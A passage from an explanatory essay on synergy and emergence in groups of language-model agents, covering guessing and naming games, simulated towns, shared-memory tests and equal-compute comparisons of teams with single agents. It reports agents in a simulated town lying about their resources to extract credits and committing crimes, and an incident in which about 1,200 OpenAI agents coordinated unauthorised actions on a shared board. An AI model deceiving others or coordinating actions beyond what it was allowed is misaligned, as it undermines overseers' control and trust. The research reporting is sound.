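None of this made the groups win significantly more often. Riedl then looked for what predicted success, using only the first ten rounds because losing groups play longer and have more time to develop patterns. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better (p = 0.014). This makes sense because agents need to aim at the same target without all making the same guess, but it is a correlation within a single game. Riedl estimates that the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by about three percentage points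 by increasing synergy, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. With 200 groups per prompt, success rates would often differ by more than that by chance.

The link to success looks even weaker in the results for other models, with 100 groups for each prompt. The table shows how often each model's groups won.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
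| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |

Three of the four models did best with personas alone. The small Llama model usually lost, yet its groups passed the pooled pair test, and their guesses jointly predicted the group's error. Qwen3's groups won more than half their games but failed the pooled version of that prediction test. If 8 was too low and 9 too high, a Qwen3 agent could get stuck rereading the instructions, without working out that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones might behave differently.

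### The case for a common test

In October 2026, Riedl and Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex argued that claims of emergence in AI should rest on information decomposition. Researchers now use "synergy" for a team outscoring its members, for a person and an AI doing better together, and for interactions among the parts of one model. Riedl and Rosas say that without a shared definition, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes.

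The criterion separates agents that move in lockstep from agents that compensate for one another, whereas simpler measures of dependence give both groups high scores. It also clarifies the argument over whether Moltbook was just a crowd of copies. Riedl and Rosas say that synchronised clones can provide only redundant information, but that members of a group can also differ because of their context. Two copies of one model could therefore be synergistic if one had an encrypted file in its context window and the other had the key.

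The guidelines don't require every study to calculate the full decomposition, which becomes impractical with six or more sources. Because the result also depends on what counts as a part, which outcome and time step the researchers choose, and how they define redundancy, the guidelines ask researchers to state these choices and try alternatives. Detecting synergy is the lowest level of evidence in the guidelines. The higher levels are finding where the synergy is, showing what causes it, controlling it and predicting it.

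The demand for precision is reasonable, but the criterion is narrower than the everyday idea of a group that is more than its members. Suppose two agents each find half of a password. They can open the account only by working together, but each half is useful information that only one agent has. Most people would call that unique information, in which case the pair has no synergy.

### Rival definitions and short runs

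Even in the password example, the answer depends on the definition of redundancy. If each half is a single random bit, each agent provides 1 bit about the password, and together they provide 2. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) points out that Williams and Beer's measure counts 1 bit of this as redundant, even though the halves are independent, because it compares how much each source reveals without checking whether they reveal the same thing. The equation for synergy then gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. If the redundancy is zero, as the paper argues it should be, the synergy is also zero.

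Riedl's pair test has the same form, with two agents' current guesses as the sources and their next two guesses as the outcome. Suppose the agents don't affect each other, and each repeats its current guess, high or low, 80% of the time. Each current guess provides 0.28 bits of information about the pair's next guesses, and together they provide 0.56. Williams and Beer's measure counts 0.28 of those bits as redundant and the other 0.28 as synergy, even though the agents are not connected.

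As a check, Riedl also used the rule that takes the smaller of the two sources' mutual information, but it gives the same answer here. Riedl calls the rule conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but in the two-source equation, overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy. In their later guidelines, Riedl and Rosas ask for a second measure from a different family, which could give a different answer from the first. Rearranging the rounds doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also disrupts each agent's connection with its own past. The whole-group test avoids the problem because it doesn't need a definition of redundancy.

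Researchers also cannot simply switch to the correct definition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that, with three or more sources, no measure can at once satisfy Williams and Beer's requirements, keep every amount at zero or above, and treat copied bits as Harder and colleagues wanted. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) found a contradiction even among requirements that only extend properties of ordinary information theory.

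Short runs also make estimates of information too high. If someone tosses two unrelated coins twice each, there is a one-in-four chance that each coin lands once on heads and once on tails. In that small sample, each coin perfectly predicts the other, so a simple estimate gives 1 bit. Otherwise it gives 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. The bias can be large in real data. In brain scans of eight people, *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) estimated about 242 bits of joint information in one visual area before correcting for it and 115 afterwards.

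In the guessing game, two agents' current and next choices can combine in 16 ways, but a game of 15 rounds has only 14 steps from one round to the next, too few to show every combination. Riedl therefore used several corrections and gave every group its own shuffled baseline. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) explains that some such baseline is necessary because these measures can vary greatly even between similar systems. Even with these precautions, the conclusions change with the amount of data. Groups given any of the three prompts passed the whole-group test on full games, but only the theory-of-mind groups passed when the test used just the first ten rounds.

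### Synergy without teamwork

Even if these problems were solved and a group certainly had synergy, that might not be remarkable. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) generated random systems and measured the balance between synergy and redundancy in each. With three variables that follow bell curves, synergy outweighed redundancy in about 63% of possible systems. With eight, fewer than one system in a thousand had more redundancy than synergy. The researchers don't know whether real systems are like this. Evolution, for example, may favour redundancy because it protects against failures. Still, synergy alone is not a sign of good organisation. Rosas has also argued that claims of emergence need synergy, which is compatible with this result because synergy can be necessary for emergence and still be common.

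A group can show synergy even if its members don't affect one another. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (Abril-Bermúdez, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) studies separate units that respond to the same random influence. Their synergy can exceed their redundancy, but only if their sensitivities to that influence follow different patterns over time. Agents that react to the same news on different schedules might therefore look synergistic without reading one another's posts. Random noise can also produce synergy, according to *Dynamical noise can enhance high-order statistical structure in complex systems* (2023). The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) concludes more generally that synergy in a system's behaviour does not imply a group-level mechanism.

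Because Riedl randomised the prompts, the experiment shows that changing the instructions changes how the agents' guesses relate to one another. An observer who only collected posts from a site like Moltbook could not show that.

### Whether synergy is a sign of intelligence

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, suggests that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence. The researchers found that synergy is concentrated in the middle layers of several language models, and that disabling the most synergistic parts hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. The synergy they measured is between the parts of a single model, so if they are right, intelligence needs synergy, but not necessarily between agents.

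The reverse doesn't hold, since the staircase lamp's switches have a full bit of synergy and no intelligence. Riedl agrees that synergy is a structural property and doesn't imply sophisticated thinking. Synergy doesn't have to involve new knowledge either. Riedl and Rosas say that if an AI only prompts a person to recall something they already knew, the result counts as synergy, because the knowledge had no effect until the two interacted.

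A positive result can still count against the sceptical argument's second premise, that linking agents adds nothing the single agents lack. If the synergy is real, the group's behaviour contains information that no member's behaviour contains, so taken literally, the premise is too strong. Such synergy was possible in the guessing game even though the agents shared only the words "too high" and "too low". But people who hope networks of agents will produce intelligence want new abilities, and information spread across several agents is not itself an ability.

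Riedl says the experiment doesn't try to show that a team beats one agent. That would be hard to show with this game. Ten guesses between 0 and 50 can add up to any total from 0 to 500. A single agent that guessed the total itself, and halved the remaining range after each "too high" or "too low", would always find the target within nine guesses. The game is difficult only because ten agents have to share the job without talking.

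## Group behaviour that no agent was told to produce

Riedl told the agents that they belonged to a group with a target. Other researchers have given agents no common aim and looked for behaviour that nobody had asked for and no agent showed alone. The simplest example is agreement on something arbitrary, such as which of several equally good names to use.

### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses the naming game, which earlier researchers had people play to study how a shared word can arise without anyone deciding on it. In each game, two agents picked at random from a group of 24 each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each then learns what the other chose. An agent's prompt contains its last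 five games and an instruction to maximise its own points, but doesn't mention the group.

Two agents choosing at random match one time in ten, so each loses an average of 35 points in an early game. Agents soon do better by reacting to their past games. In a version with only two letters, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that becomes slightly more common by luck therefore matches more often, and more agents switch to it. With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using one letter, and groups of 200 did so too. Agents earned points for matching their partners, but nothing rewarded agreement across the group. Moltbook didn't reward matching of any kind, and its agents never developed common reference points.

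Some letters also won more often than others, even when agents had no initial preference. Given only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third game, it chose M 56.3% of the time. Most of the difference comes from agents that had failed to match twice. Among these, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. This small preference for M produces more matches on M, which lead more agents to choose it, until the group settles on it.

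A few stubborn agents could sometimes overturn a settled convention. The researchers added agents that always played the other letter and looked for the smallest share that would convert everyone else. For Llama 3 it was as low as 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, when the group had settled on the letter that usually lost. For Llama 2 it was as high as 67%. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

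*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), by three of the same researchers and a colleague, uses the same game to study groups much too large to run with live models. The researchers asked each of four models how likely it was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five games. Simulated agents then drew their choices from a table of the answers. The researchers checked the simulations against games between live models and found close agreement.

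With meaningful words, groups could strengthen or reverse the preference of a single agent, or develop one that single agents lacked. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet 60% of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and all groups of 1,000. A few chance matches can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group they average out, so a slight bias in how agents react to their histories decides the result.

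### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) offered no such reward in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z", with half the group starting on each side. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and told it to reply with "the opinion you want to support". Agents had no memory of earlier turns. The study appeared in Science Advances in 2026 and led to headlines about a thousand agents agreeing without instructions.

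In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. One formula described how nine of the ten models responded to the list:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion. That opinion's lead, m, is the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority.

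Suppose 60 agents in a group of 100 support k and 40 support z, giving k a lead of 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent chooses k with a probability of 77%, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, less than k's current share of 60%, so the majority tends to shrink. A lasting majority requires a β above 1. Complete agreement requires a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, because otherwise a few agents keep leaving the majority. That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

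For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is rough because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a simple explanation for the limit on group size. An agent can easily see that 75 out of 100 names support k, but a narrow lead is harder to notice in a long list. On this account, agreement fails because agents misread the list, so a group's maximum size reflects how accurately they read more than how readily they conform. De Marzo and his co-authors had reported that models counted about equally well in short and long lists. Both could be right, because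 an agent that can count when asked to may not count when asked only for its opinion.

The researchers compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. The comparison is weak because people in such groups have to know one another, while the agents only read a list. De Marzo told Öz (2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*) that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Following the majority can do harm when there is a right answer, because agents that copy the leading answer lose the benefit of voting independently.

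### Inventors and towns

In August 2026, Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler at MIT published SwarmWorld, an experiment with AI agents in a simulated landscape. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of initially identical agents designed devices and wrote programs to control them. The researchers then removed the agents and exposed the devices to disturbances the agents hadn't seen. This tested how well the devices worked, however persuasively the agents had described them.

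Some agents came to specialise in exploring, building, maintaining or coordinating. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers as saying that "no agent was assigned to be an explorer, builder, maintainer, or cultural broker". Agents reused one another's inventions mostly after finding them in the landscape, and less often after hearing about them.

The researchers compared these societies with the best results from agents that worked in isolation. The connected agents built a wider range of devices that held up better as a collection, but isolated agents remained competitive on the single best device. This indicates that building on what others have left behind helps to maintain many technologies, though one lucky or talented inventor may be enough to produce the best one.

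*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, ran five copies of a town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, more than 120 tools, and a constitution that they could amend by a 70% vote at the town hall. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the tools made all three possible. Agents that ran out of energy died.

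The table combines the paper's figures with crime counts from Fortune (2026) for the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns and from Gadget Review's *AI Models Ran A Simulated Society* for the Grok town.

| Model | Survivors | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 |
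| GPT-5-mini | 0 (ended after seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 |

For the mixed town, heise's *Research simulation* reports more than 350 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

The agents in the Claude town behaved less well than the table suggests. They cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which counts as rubber-stamping on the researchers' scale. The town also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent lied about its resources. Typically, the agent claimed to be out of credits and said it would shut down unless others sent some, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits.

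Akkil and colleagues put most weight on the mixed town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves, but in only 0.4% when they lived with other models. Claude agents committed no violations among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. The researchers conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on which other agents it lives with. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The figures come from one run of each town, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents and two Claude agents. Agents running on the same model also differed a great deal. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 crimes between them, while the third committed three. With so few agents, chance could account for much of the change.

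### Separating emergence from training

All these groups did something that no prompt had requested, but that is weak evidence of emergence. Nobody told Moltbook's agents to write like Reddit users either, and they did so because their models had learned from Reddit. Four questions help to distinguish what a group produces from what its members bring to it:

- Does one agent do it alone?
- Did developers train the model to do it?
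- Does it survive when the labels are unfamiliar?
- Does it stop when researchers cut the link between the agents?

Whether a single agent appears biased depends on the test. A Llama agent with an empty memory shows no preference between Q and M, so a tester who only asked it to pick a letter would call it unbiased. The same agent does show a preference when given a history of two failed games, even with no other agent present. Flint and colleagues used a table of one model's answers to work out what thousands of interacting agents would do. Researchers could therefore have predicted the group's bias from a single agent, but they would have needed to know which histories a group creates and to simulate what follows from them. Ordinary tests of one model at a time don't include either step.

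De Marzo and his co-authors found something similar. A single agent shown a list already tends to follow the majority, and the formula describes that agent's behaviour. In a group, agents make this choice repeatedly, which turns a mild tendency into complete agreement.

The role of training is harder to assess because developers rarely publish what they trained a model on. Ashery and colleagues report that conventions and group biases also appear in models without fine-tuning, so developers didn't have to teach them to cooperate. But human writing is full of people who copy what works and side with the majority, and models trained to continue text tend to continue the main pattern in a list, so the individual habits are probably learned. Training doesn't determine which letter a particular group will choose, though, and in small groups the choice changes from run to run.

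The simulated societies provide weaker evidence of group behaviour that no agent was told to produce. Explorers, builders and coordinators are stock characters in games and stories, so agents in SwarmWorld may have recognised these roles and adopted them. In Emergence World, the researchers supplied the constitution, the town hall and the voting rules, so the Claude agents passed laws so readily partly because they had been given a legislature. Crime rates differed greatly between otherwise identical towns that each ran on a single model, which suggests that much of each town's behaviour came from its model.

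Meaningless labels are useful because there is no right choice among them for a model to have learned. The naming game worked with various sets of letters, although agents that could pick from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly chose A from the start. The opinion experiment worked with "k" and "z" but not with "yes" and "no". The models' trained preference for "yes" was so strong that they no longer followed the majority consistently, even when the researchers kept swapping which opinion had which name. The tendency to agree is general, but what a group agrees on can depend heavily on the words, and Flint and colleagues found that the effect of meaningful words also depends on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four kinds started out with nearly the same preferences.

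Emergence World had no such variation, since all five towns had a police station and a town hall. A town with the same rules but invented names for everything would help show whether the agents were working out how to live together or imitating life in a small American town.

Comparing connected agents with isolated ones shows most clearly which group behaviours depend on contact. If 50 agents chose between k and z without seeing the list, they would all agree by chance about once in 560 trillion attempts. In SwarmWorld, isolated agents made a narrower range of devices, but their best device was no worse. Akkil and colleagues changed the mix of models but didn't run a town whose agents couldn't communicate, so it is unclear which behaviours there depended on contact.

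*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), from Tampere University, reports the most direct test of this kind. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes, which the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. The agents weren't told that the others existed or that all four shared the store. Two of them each had half of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the other had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both also had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

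With the shared store, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store that looked exactly like the shared one, the two never both got the right answer in 50 runs of either version, so their joint success depended on sharing the store.

An agent that couldn't finish the calculation saved its half, checked its notes again before answering, and found the missing half there. This second check depended on a clause in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". Agents running on GPT-6 Astra read one another's notes in all 50 runs with the clause and in one run without it. Models also differed in whether they saved their half. The notes didn't include the author's name, so an agent could have mistaken another's result for an old note of its own. The researchers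 say that future work should distinguish using another agent's output from intending to communicate.

The four questions give different answers for each experiment.

| Experiment | One agent alone | Trained | Unfamiliar labels | Link cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Biased only after a history of games | Copying what works, probably | Agreement survives | Agreement stops |
| Choice between two opinions | Follows a majority if shown one | Conformity, probably | Agreement survives | Agreement stops |
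| SwarmWorld | Can match the group's best device | Familiar roles, possibly | Unclear | Range of devices shrinks |
| Emergence World | Unclear | Much depends on the model | No comparison | No comparison |
| Shared notes | Cannot solve the problem | Saving and rechecking, probably | Task supplied the labels | Success stops |

Group behaviour can therefore be both emergent and trained. In the best-controlled experiments, linking agents turns their learned habits into a result that none of them could reach separately. This counts against the sceptical argument's second premise, that linking agents adds nothing they lack. But the gains in these cases are modest. The group gets a convention, or one agent gets a number it needs from another. In the Tampere experiment, an agent given both numbers wouldn't have needed a partner.

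### The dispute over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was running in parallel used a shared message board to coordinate unauthorised actions. Commentators agreed that this was a serious failure but disagreed about what kind of event it was.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the most dramatic account. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* quotes him describing "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Patel also compared leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. The comparison has a basis, since agents can use text left by others that have stopped running, much as people inherit from the dead. But "civilization" also suggests loyalty, ambition and a sense of history, and shared text is not evidence of those.

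Cal Newport, a computer scientist, answered that each agent is just a "prompt loop", his name for the cycle that a harness runs. He described a swarm as one loop handing parts of its job to others to keep prompts short. That is true of most commercial agent teams, but not of this case. On 1 September, Newport added a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops, with little or no central direction. The correction considerably weakens his original point, because cooperation is part of the design when a coordinator divides one job among helpers, but these agents had separate jobs, so their cooperation needs another explanation.

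Newport's warning about the agents' written reasoning is better supported. OpenAI published extracts from this reasoning, but Claude's account of how it adds numbers showed that such text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The text can also draw on science fiction, as posts on Moltbook did. An agent's exclamation on finding other agents is therefore weak evidence that it was excited.

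The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related objection, that Patel's account is full of unwarranted anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to things that aren't human). Venkatesh Rao, who writes about technology and organisations, reports Seth's criticism and accepts it where Patel writes about agents feeling frustrated or experiencing time. But as with Block's nation of China, doubts about feelings don't call into question what the group can do.

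Rao takes a position between the enthusiasts and the sceptics. He thinks the agents clearly made plans and organised themselves to some extent, but that nobody has shown them inventing an ultimate goal of their own. He criticises Patel for letting an apt comparison grow into a whole story, and says people who dismiss the incident as ordinary bad security make the same mistake. He writes that "Pheromone chemistry does not make ant-colony trail formation merely a chemical spill", meaning that ordinary parts don't make the organisation ordinary.

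Michael Morris goes further than Rao. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026), he argues that the agents formed a tribe and not a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours. A tribe has shared norms, ideals that members make sacrifices for, and institutions that outlast them. Morris believes the agents developed all three spontaneously, in the same order as early humans.

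The distinction between swarms and tribes is useful because it depends on what the agents shared, not on how excited they sounded. The comparison with human evolution is much less convincing. Early humans had no written descriptions of norms and institutions, whereas language models were trained on an enormous number of them. Agents that set up rules and offices may be recombining what they learned about human organisations. Such rules could still work, but they wouldn't show that the agents had repeated the process by which people first came up with them.

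OpenAI's account of the model is the best evidence on whether the collaboration was emergent. A reader commenting on Newport's post quotes the company's report as saying that the internal research model with the broadest role in the incident "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". The reader concludes that the collaboration wasn't emergent, since the model did what OpenAI had designed it to do. Newport also writes in a correction that the communication was somewhat expected because the model had been tuned for cooperation.

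The statement explains a lot, because a model trained to collaborate should be more willing to answer another agent, share results and accept a division of work, and one trained to persist should be slower to give up on a blocked task. The incident doesn't prove that any large collection of capable agents will organise itself, and Moltbook is good evidence against that claim.

But training a model to collaborate doesn't specify what hundreds of copies will do when they have separate tasks and no manager. Another of Newport's readers made this distinction, pointing out that delegating work to helpers is an old technique and that nobody could be sure the skill would carry over. In the naming game, the agents' habit of switching after a mismatch is easy to understand, yet the researchers had to run the game to learn which letter would win. Similarly, OpenAI trained its models to collaborate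 but seems not to have foreseen how they would organise themselves.

The other three questions are difficult to answer because the incident wasn't an experiment. Rao reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems and investigated the case, judged that comparable single agents would have been unlikely to achieve some of what the group did. That judgement supports a real group effect, but it isn't based on a measured comparison. METR also relied on AI agents to analyse a huge volume of records, and warned that these agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. This could have made the group look more impressive or better coordinated than it was.

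A contained experiment on a harmless task could help show why the agents organised themselves. Researchers could run a model with and without collaboration training, and give each version either a shared board or private ones that look the same. If only the trained version organised itself, OpenAI's statement would explain most of what happened. If both did, Morris's claim of spontaneity would be much stronger, although the untrained version would still have learned about organisations from human writing.

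## Whether a team beats one agent given the same computation

When researchers compare a team of agents with a single agent, the team nearly always makes more model calls. If five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again, they make ten calls, while the single agent usually makes one. The team might do better because its members talked, or only because ten attempts are better than one. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's incident in July, because the group also had far more computation than one agent.

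An equal-compute comparison gives the single agent as much computation as the team. The agent can use it to think for longer, or to answer the question many times and take the most common answer. The second method is majority voting, also called self-consistency when one model makes all the attempts. The attempts don't share information, so any gain from voting can't come from communication.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six quantities that researchers could hold equal when giving two systems the same computation: the tokens a model writes while reasoning, all the tokens it reads and writes, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools. No experiment can match all six, so the paper proposes a one-sided rule. To show that communication helped, researchers need a competing system that used at least as much of the matched quantity and still did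 worse. To rule out a benefit, they need one that used no more and did at least as well.

### What messages can add

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to do better. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that the team's members write after reading C.

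1. The messages depend only on C and perhaps on chance. Someone who already knows C therefore learns nothing more about Y from reading M.
2. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that processing information can't add to what it reveals about something else. The mutual information therefore satisfies I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
3. Suppose the team has some rule for turning its messages into an answer. An agent that has C could write the same messages itself and apply the same rule, and it would be right exactly as often.
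4. The lowest error rate that anyone can achieve with C is therefore no higher than the lowest rate achievable with M.

For example, suppose a case file shows which of four equally likely suspects committed a theft. The file contains 2 bits of information about who did it. If one agent reads the file and tells another only that the thief is one of two brothers among the suspects, the message contains 1 bit, and the second agent can only guess between the brothers.

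The argument compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, so it assumes that the single agent uses its whole context well. But real models overlook things in long texts. If an agent in effect works from a damaged copy of C, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will do at least as well as a team working from good messages. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and predict that teams will become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly.

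The argument also assumes that one agent can read everything. If the members of a team start with different evidence, a message can tell its reader something new. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition as

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0

where X_shared is what all K agents can read and X₁ to X_K are the parts that only one agent has. In words, the private parts taken together must reveal something about the answer that the shared part doesn't. They may do so only jointly, which is the case of synergy. The agents in the Tampere experiment, who each had half of a problem, met this condition. Even then, someone could give all the evidence to a single agent, unless it is too long for one context window or nobody is allowed to pool it.

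When all the agents have the same evidence, messages can't add information, but discussion may still help. A model with limited abilities often improves if it works on the same material for longer, and discussion is one way to do that. Experiments are needed to find out whether it works better than thinking alone or voting.

### What a discussion costs and what it does to answers

A discussion costs more than its number of agents suggests. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on, each reads the answers that the others gave in the round before. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses the cost in single samples, where a sample is one reading of the question and one answer:

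KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

KT is the number of turns the agents take, each counted as one sample. The rest of the formula accounts for the agents reading one another's answers, and r is the answer's share of the tokens in a sample. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the questions, r is 0.5. The agents take 10 turns and read 20 answers, each counted as half a sample, so the debate uses the equivalent of 20 samples. A third round would bring the total to 35. A fair comparison therefore sets the two-round debate against a vote among 20 independent answers. The formula counts a token read the same as a token written, although reading is usually cheaper.

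Talking can also spoil good answers. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. If 60 of 100 agents are right at the start, 12 of the other 40 improve and 6 of the 60 get worse, so 66 are right after one round. If 90 are right at the start, only 3 improve and 9 get worse, leaving 84. Gains and losses balance at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

Each round of discussion moves a group's accuracy closer to 75%, so a group that starts above that level gets worse and a group that starts below it gets better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this level the conformity-to-truth threshold. The calculation assumes that agents correct wrong answers and spoil right ones at fixed rates, whereas a real agent is probably more likely to change its answer when everyone disagrees with it. If agents can test a proposed correction, for instance by running code, they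 will spoil fewer right answers, and the threshold will rise towards 100%.

### Results at equal cost

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several linked facts, using four models, five kinds of team, and reasoning limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens for the whole system. The team closest to their theory was sequential. A planner split the question into steps, and each agent passed its result to the next. In the debates, two agents answered, criticised each other's answers and left the final decision to a third. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and both sets of questions.

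| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, the teams did better. With 500 or more, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best for every model and set of questions. The sequential team stayed behind, but the debating agents had nearly caught up at 10,000 tokens. The single agent also used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed. The experiment covered only text questions that need no tools.

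The systems succeeded on different questions, which the averages don't show. In one set of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only as a single agent and 72 right only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This helped when the single agent had stopped looking too early, but at other times the team drifted from the question.

Tran and Kiela also tested the agents with damaged context. When they replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent, as they had predicted. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead.

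Most published studies don't control the budget this carefully. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine of them, covering 516 team configurations. Five of the nine compared teams with both a single run and a vote. The team beat the single run in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 it did no better than the vote.

One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows how this happens. These are the average accuracies over 14 combinations of model and test.

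| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.670 |
| Vote among five answers | 0.747 |
| Debate among five agents | 0.715 |

Debate scored 4.5 percentage points higher than a single agent, but about three points lower than a vote on the debaters' own first answers, which they gave before reading one another's. The discussion that followed used more computation and lowered accuracy, so it does not explain the gain over a single agent.

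Across the nine studies, teams averaged 4.2 points below rivals that voted or had a matched budget. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't represent research on teams in general. The deficit also averaged only 1.2 points in the comparisons that matched some resource. Still, the choice of rival matters. One method gained 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but lost 2.4 in a later audit.

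Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On 250 exam questions, five copies that debated for three rounds got 56.7% right and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. But all five copies ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so the debate would much more often mislead someone who took agreement as a sign of reliability.

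The experiment also included problems that met the condition for useful messages. In these problems, which psychologists call hidden profiles, five agents had to choose among four options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while the facts divided among them favoured the right one. The agents did poorly on 200 such problems.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Vote among agents with partial evidence | 1.0% |
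| Debate among agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| The same debate, with messages from unrelated problems | 24.8% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

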